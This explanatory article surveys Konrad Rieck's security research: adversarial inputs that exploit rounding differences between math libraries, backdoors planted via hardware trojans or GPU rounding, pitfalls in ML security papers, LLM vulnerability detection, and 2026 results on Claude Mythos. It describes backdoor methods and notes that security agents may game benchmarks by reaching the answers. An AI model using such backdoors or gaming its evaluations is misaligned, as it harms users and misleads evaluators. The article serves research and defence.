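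The word "typically" is fair, but others study the layer too. Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025) found that parallel calculation on a GPU can cause a wrong prediction with no change to the input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that a method for verifying neural networks can be right in theory but wrong about the network that actually runs. This weakens the hope Rieck placed in verification in 2018.

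The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down after each addition. It calculates 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, because it rounds 1008 up. Mathematical libraries add numbers in different orders to suit different processors, so their results differ slightly. For two random matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the difference is about 0.0000000006. That doesn't matter when a linear classifier's score is 8, but when the score is almost exactly zero, the classifier may give +1 with one library and −1 with another.

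Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, showed how to produce such inputs on purpose, calling them Chimera examples. They assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the model and the libraries. The search assigns each library a different label and changes the picture toward all of these labels, and the conflicting changes keep it close to the boundary. The search also rounds the picture to 8-bit pixel values at every step, so the result is a valid image file.

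The experiments covered six libraries, tested in pairs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack succeeded for 27% to 44% of the pictures when both libraries ran on ordinary processors, and for all of them when one was Nvidia's GPU library. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the rates were 9% to 18% and 95% to 96%, respectively. The paper attributes the difference to convolution, an operation in which a network slides a small filter across the picture. The libraries for ordinary processors appear to share one implementation of it, while Nvidia's has its own.

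Adversarial training did not help enough, so the paper proposes adding a tiny amount of noise that depends on the input and a secret key. Rieck's 2018 objection to randomisation doesn't apply here, because the same input always gets the same noise, so averaging can't remove it. When the attacker knew everything except the key, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most tests on two datasets of small images, and to 0.69% in the worst one. The paper reports no such test for ImageNet. In BIFOLD's *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, Rieck describes a "constant cat-and-mouse game" and says the defence makes the attack much harder but does not easily eliminate the problem.

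This attack is easy for anyone who has the model, since the libraries are readily available. Möller and colleagues admit that attackers do not always have such access, and say they chose a strong attacker to test their defence properly. That is a good reason, but it is no evidence of how common the attack will be.

It is also unclear what an attacker gains from a Chimera example. An attacker who knows the model can make an ordinary adversarial example that fools it with every library. A Chimera example is better only if the disagreement between libraries is itself useful, for instance because investigators who rerun the picture on another computer get a harmless answer. BIFOLD mentions that attackers might hide their traces this way.

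The picture must also arrive almost unchanged. For two ordinary processors, the region of disagreement around a Chimera example rarely extends beyond 100 of the smallest steps the number format allows. Brightening a medium-grey pixel by one 8-bit level changes its value by about 65,000 such steps, so photographing or recompressing the picture would probably destroy the effect.

### A backdoor in the chip

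The other attack in the KIT talk needs far more access. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues hid a backdoor in a hardware accelerator, a circuit that speeds up a model's calculations (*Evil from Within*, 2023). In BIFOLD's *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024), Rieck explains that existing defences against backdoors all assume that the hardware is trustworthy.

The attacker needs access twice. Before or during manufacture, somebody adds a hidden circuit, known as a hardware trojan, to the accelerator chip. This person could be the designer, a supplier, the manufacturer or someone who intercepts the design files. Nobody knows yet which model the chip will run, so the trojan does nothing at first. Later, the attacker needs access to a device with the chip, such as a car in a workshop, to copy its model and load a backdoor made for that model. The trojan then replaces a few parameters whenever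 the chip runs the model. The model file doesn't change, so checking it doesn't reveal the backdoor.

A chip has little room for extra data, so the backdoor must change as few parameters as possible:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\theta^*+\delta}(x) = y_s, \quad f_{\theta^*+\delta}(x + T) = y_t$$

The first term counts the changed parameters. The altered model must still label every example x correctly, but it must give the attacker's label when the trigger T is added to x.

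The team attacked a traffic-sign model running on a commercial Xilinx accelerator. Their backdoor made the model read stop signs as right-of-way signs when a trigger covered 6.25% of the picture. Before the model was prepared for the chip, changing seven parameters gave a success rate of 90%. The chip stores parameters less precisely, which weakened the backdoor, so the team settled on 30 changes and a success rate of 78%. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model on the chip. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

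More than one attempt in five fails, although the abstract says that the attack "reliably manipulates" recognition. The prototype also skips part of the second break-in. The accelerator ran on a programmable chip, which the team reconfigured to load the backdoor. A mass-produced chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden way to receive the new parameters, and the team did not build one.

As a defence, an operator can run the same model in software and compare many of its answers with the chip's. This may expose the manipulation but not the trigger, and Warnecke and colleagues say suitable methods are still missing. Shuffling the order in which the chip receives the parameters would stop the trojan from finding the right ones. They also call for trusted factories and consider it unrealistic to search finished chips for trojans. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2023) are more optimistic, and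 their *Trojan Awakener* describes a method from chip failure analysis that can find almost all kinds of dormant trojan in programmable hardware, which Rieck's team also used.

Krachenfels and colleagues also consider it relatively hard to plant a trojan in a custom chip. Warnecke and colleagues accept that their attacker needs significant capabilities, but argue that these are "within reach of large-scale adversaries like nation-states and multinational corporations". They point to military and aerospace systems.

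For an ordinary car, this is a roundabout attack. Somebody who can load a backdoor into the chip can probably tamper with the model or the brakes instead, and somebody who only wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Attacking the chip makes sense only against a victim who carefully checks the software and the model. It also allows a long delay, since an attacker could put the trojan into every vehicle and load the backdoor into a few chosen ones years later.

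Rieck's group has since found an easier way to achieve part of this. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) manipulate the model instead of the chip, and an attacker could upload such a model to a public platform. They move the model's decision boundary very close to one chosen picture, then adjust the parameters until rounding differences between two GPUs give the picture different labels. The model can then pass a test on the developer's GPU and fail on the one in production. The attack worked in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs that calculated differently, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

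The attacker now needs only a victim who downloads a model and runs it on known hardware, which is much easier to arrange than access to a chip factory. But the backdoor is weaker. It works only for pictures the attacker has chosen, rather than for any picture with a trigger, and the attack becomes ineffective with more than four chosen pictures. The backdoor is also easy to remove. At most 6% of the backdoors still worked after a single step of further training on clean data, so a developer who adapts a downloaded model to a new task may well erase one unknowingly.

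## Why published results are often too good

Rieck and his co-authors use the word "pitfall" for a flaw in a study's design or evaluation that makes a learning system look better than it is. They have written less about the opposite error, such as when an attack that works only in a laboratory makes a system look weaker than it is.

### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), which Rieck wrote with Arp, Quiring and others, identifies ten pitfalls, from collecting the data to running the finished system. It won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium, and the magazine Communications of the ACM published a shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, in 2024.

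The team looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, covering ten years and subjects from malware detection to online scams. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately, then discussed it with a third, and gave it the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Only 22% of the pitfalls found were discussed in the papers themselves.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present in |
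|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data | Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
| Learning | Data snooping | The model learns from data it would not have in practice | 57% |
| Learning | Spurious correlations | The model relies on shortcuts unrelated to the task | 20% |
| Learning | Biased parameters | Researchers tune the system on the test data | 10% |
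| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Researchers leave out simple or established methods | 20% |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate measures | The chosen score hides important errors | 33% |
| Evaluation | Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Operation | Lab-only evaluation | Researchers neither test in practice nor discuss the limits | 47% |
| Operation | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning itself | 17% |

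Including partial cases raises the figures considerably, to 90% for sampling bias, 73% for data snooping and more than half for inappropriate threat models.

Data snooping can be hard to notice. Researchers normally keep some data back for the final test, but they may already have used these data to choose features or remove outliers. They may also ignore when the data were created. If they train a malware detector on apps from 2020 and test it on apps from 2018, the detector benefits from later information that would be unavailable in real use.

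Spurious correlations often come from sampling bias. If most of the attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, a model may learn to recognise the addresses there instead of the attacks. An inappropriate threat model also inflates results, because the measured detection rate holds only as long as attackers don't react. Drebin's detection rate, for example, dropped sharply once attackers reacted.

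Rieck told BIFOLD for *Cybersecurity under scrutiny* (2022) that the pitfalls are "widespread even in carefully conducted top research". Arp and colleagues are gentler in the paper itself, writing that nobody should read it as "a finger-pointing exercise" and praising all 30 papers for their contributions. One of the 30 is the original paper on Drebin, so the criticism also covers Arp's and Rieck's own work.

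They also asked 135 of the reviewed papers' authors for their opinion. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. All accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall. They named 2.77 on average, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. Forty-eight said the work helped to raise awareness, but average agreement with the specific findings was only 63%. Those who wrote the other 17 papers may well have been less sympathetic.

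The team picked the 30 papers to cover prominent uses of machine learning, so the sample isn't random. Counting pitfalls also doesn't show how far off a result is, so the team ran experiments to measure that.

### Two experiments

Researchers studying Android malware usually collect apps from several stores. In a large public collection, most harmless apps come from Google Play, while most malware comes from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin's classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play instead.

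Drebin's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. With another published set of features, the rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to tell which store an app came from. Drebin's accuracy, the share of all apps it classified correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that labeled every app harmless would score 91%.

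The other experiment tested Kitsune, a network intrusion detector built from 13 small neural networks that takes 115 measurements for every data packet. Its developers had recorded about two hours of traffic on a small network during a simulated infection with Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a method that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count falls outside the range

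$$[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,]$$

Here Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles of the counts in normal traffic, so the middle half of the counts lies between them. With no false alarms, counting caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 87.3%.

The recording was too easy to justify a detector as complicated as Kitsune, and a simple baseline would have shown this. Counting packets might still miss Mirai on a real network, where the infection would be a tiny part of the traffic, and Kitsune may be better at detecting other attacks.

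A pitfall doesn't always ruin a method. The team also found that systems that identify programmers by their coding style relied heavily on unused code that people had copied from one task to the next. Removing that code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. After retraining without it, the systems lost only 6% to 7%.

### Why a 99% detector can be wrong 99% of the time

Even correct measurements can mislead if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If 100 out of 1,000,000 events are attacks, it catches 99 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms. Less than 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

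The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If b is the base rate (the share of attacks among all events), t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Catching the last attack would barely help, because it would add one real alarm to 9,999 false ones. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

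Arp and colleagues use a milder example, with one attack for every 100 harmless events, and false alarms still slightly outnumber correct ones. They recommend reporting precision together with the detection rate. The same arithmetic applies to the Microsoft competition that Rieck's own group won. It allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless files, which would mean 1,000 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 such files.

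### What language models learn about vulnerable code

Large language models have brought new pitfalls. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of them. Its 15 authors include three of the 2022 authors but not Rieck. The team checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 and found at least one pitfall in each. A typical problem is that nobody outside the company knows what a commercial model was trained on, so the test data may have been included. When the team added 20% of the test data to the training data, scores rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

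Rieck's group asked whether language models beat a very simple baseline at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers can exploit. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, a paper for the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) used about 225,000 functions (small, named sections of a program) from open-source programs, 6,062 of them vulnerable. They trained five language models for code to pick out the vulnerable functions and, for comparison, an ordinary classifier on 23 code metrics, which are simple counts such as the number of local variables or the depth of nested loops.

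They scored each method by F1, which combines precision P with the detection rate R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best language model, UniXcoder, scored 20.7% at finding vulnerable functions, compared with 20.3% for code metrics and 4.4% for random guessing. A score of 20% could mean, for example, that a model finds one in five vulnerable functions and that four out of five of its alarms are false. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the metrics' score. Longer and more complicated functions presumably offer more room for mistakes, but no one can locate a mistake from a function's length or complexity alone.

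Equal scores don't prove that the language models work in the same way, so the team compared earlier and later versions of each function to measure how each edit changed the metrics and the model's prediction. Changes in the metrics explained 42% of the variation in the changes to UniXcoder's predictions, and 38% and 25% for two other models of the same size.

For the two largest models, with about seven billion parameters each, the figure was close to zero. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models rely on other simple features, since a deeper analysis should have produced better scores. But they acknowledge that many vulnerabilities can't be recognised from one function without the surrounding program, so even a model that understood code well might have scored badly. Their conclusion that language models work at a "similarly shallow level" to code metrics is therefore convincing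 only for the smaller models.

The only general-purpose models in the study were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both long outdated. Without special training, they scored barely above chance. The team saw little promise in simply making models larger, and recommended breaking the task into steps and giving models more context.

### Testing agents that look for weaknesses

AI agents work in steps, and they can examine a whole program and run it. In a short article from May 2026 (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*), Rieck and three co-authors argue that the ability of these agents is harder to measure. The article grew out of a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl and discusses three problems with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents.

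An agent that is good at finding weaknesses may exploit the benchmark itself and get a high score without solving the tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that most benchmarks rely on the agent behaving well, which they consider the wrong assumption when testing adversarial thinking. They want the agent strictly isolated from the answers, in an environment more secure than the software it has to examine. They also suggest canaries, hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to see. If a canary turns up in an agent's output, the score can't be trusted, though its absence is much weaker evidence that the agent was honest.

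Benchmarks also become outdated. Researchers used intrusion detection data from the 1990s for over a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. With language models, a newer model may also have been trained on descriptions of the flaws and their fixes. Researchers can't prevent this form of data snooping by splitting their data carefully. The article compares a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. New tasks make results from different years harder to compare, so the article suggests keeping a stable set alongside them.

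The third problem is runtime uncertainty. The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, and the code it writes may contain flaws that distort the result. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend repeating each test and reporting the spread and the worst case as well as the average. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs is good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for a company that relies on a single scan.

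Finally, they propose introspection, which means recording the agent's code, tools and file access from outside and checking how it reached its answer. This takes a lot of work, and the article doesn't test how well it would work. But a benchmark from the same month, *ExploitGym* by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), already includes a version of it. A second AI agent reads the record of each successful attempt and judges whether it used the intended flaw.

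### Claude Mythos at the May 2026 briefing

ExploitGym came up at the Science Media Center briefing on 13 May 2026 because Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, who co-wrote it, was on the panel with Rieck. Journalists wanted to know how seriously to take Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because it was good at finding vulnerabilities.

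Rieck accepted that Mythos both finds flaws and exploits them, and Holz's evidence supported him. Holz said that Mozilla had been fixing about 270 flaws found by Mythos. In ExploitGym, with standard protections switched off, the preview version of Mythos exploited 157 of 898 known flaws within two hours each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. With the protections on, both still succeeded sometimes, but less often. The academic researchers designed the test, but Anthropic and OpenAI ran it on their own models.

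Rieck said it was still unknown which kinds of flaw Mythos finds, and called this one of the most exciting questions. He added that no such model could ever find all possible vulnerabilities, and that he could prove it. He didn't give the proof, but Weissberg and colleagues cite a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, which implies that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it has a given kind of flaw. The theorem doesn't limit how many of the flaws in real software a model can find, and Rieck granted that a model might find almost all of them.

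Rieck thought attackers had an advantage for the moment, but not a huge one. He expected that systems would probably become safer once people got through the wave of newly discovered flaws. The flaws "are all already there", he argued, whether or not anyone knows about them, so each discovery is a chance to remove one. Even the ability to exploit flaws helps defenders, because it shows which reports are real. When other panellists warned that freely available models would soon catch up, he replied that every company could use the same models to check its own software. He wanted more pressure on manufacturers to do so.

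Rieck's group used freely available models to write personalised phishing emails, which almost tripled the share of people who clicked. He pointed out that clicking is not the same as handing over personal data, and that nobody needs the newest models to write such emails.

### What happened later in 2026

Rieck's forecast depends on people fixing flaws about as fast as AI finds them, which has not happened in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public record of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic and its partners use Mythos to search important software for flaws. By early November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, it had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

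Some of the findings may not matter. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings are correct, yet the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both figures could be right, because a report can describe a real bug that isn't a security problem. Rieck also made this distinction at the briefing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. The record also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck knew of only two cases of attackers exploiting any of the 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which fits Rieck's view that the attackers' advantage is modest.

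Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that the issues came from 25 projects and included protections that had been silently disabled. Such faults are easy to overlook because the program keeps working. Models still have trouble exploiting flaws. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), agents could crash an operating system but failed to gain the precise control that the tasks required.

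These results contradict Weissberg and colleagues' pessimism about better models, but not their measurements, which came from testing small or older models on isolated functions. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview used the same agent software, but Opus exploited 15 flaws and Mythos 157, so the tools alone can't explain the progress. That test measures only exploitation, but Mozilla's fixes suggest that discovery has improved too. The group's advice to use more context and smaller steps has held up better, since that is how agents work. It is still worth comparing agents with the group's simple baseline, a list of a project's most complicated functions, because the list takes almost no effort to produce.
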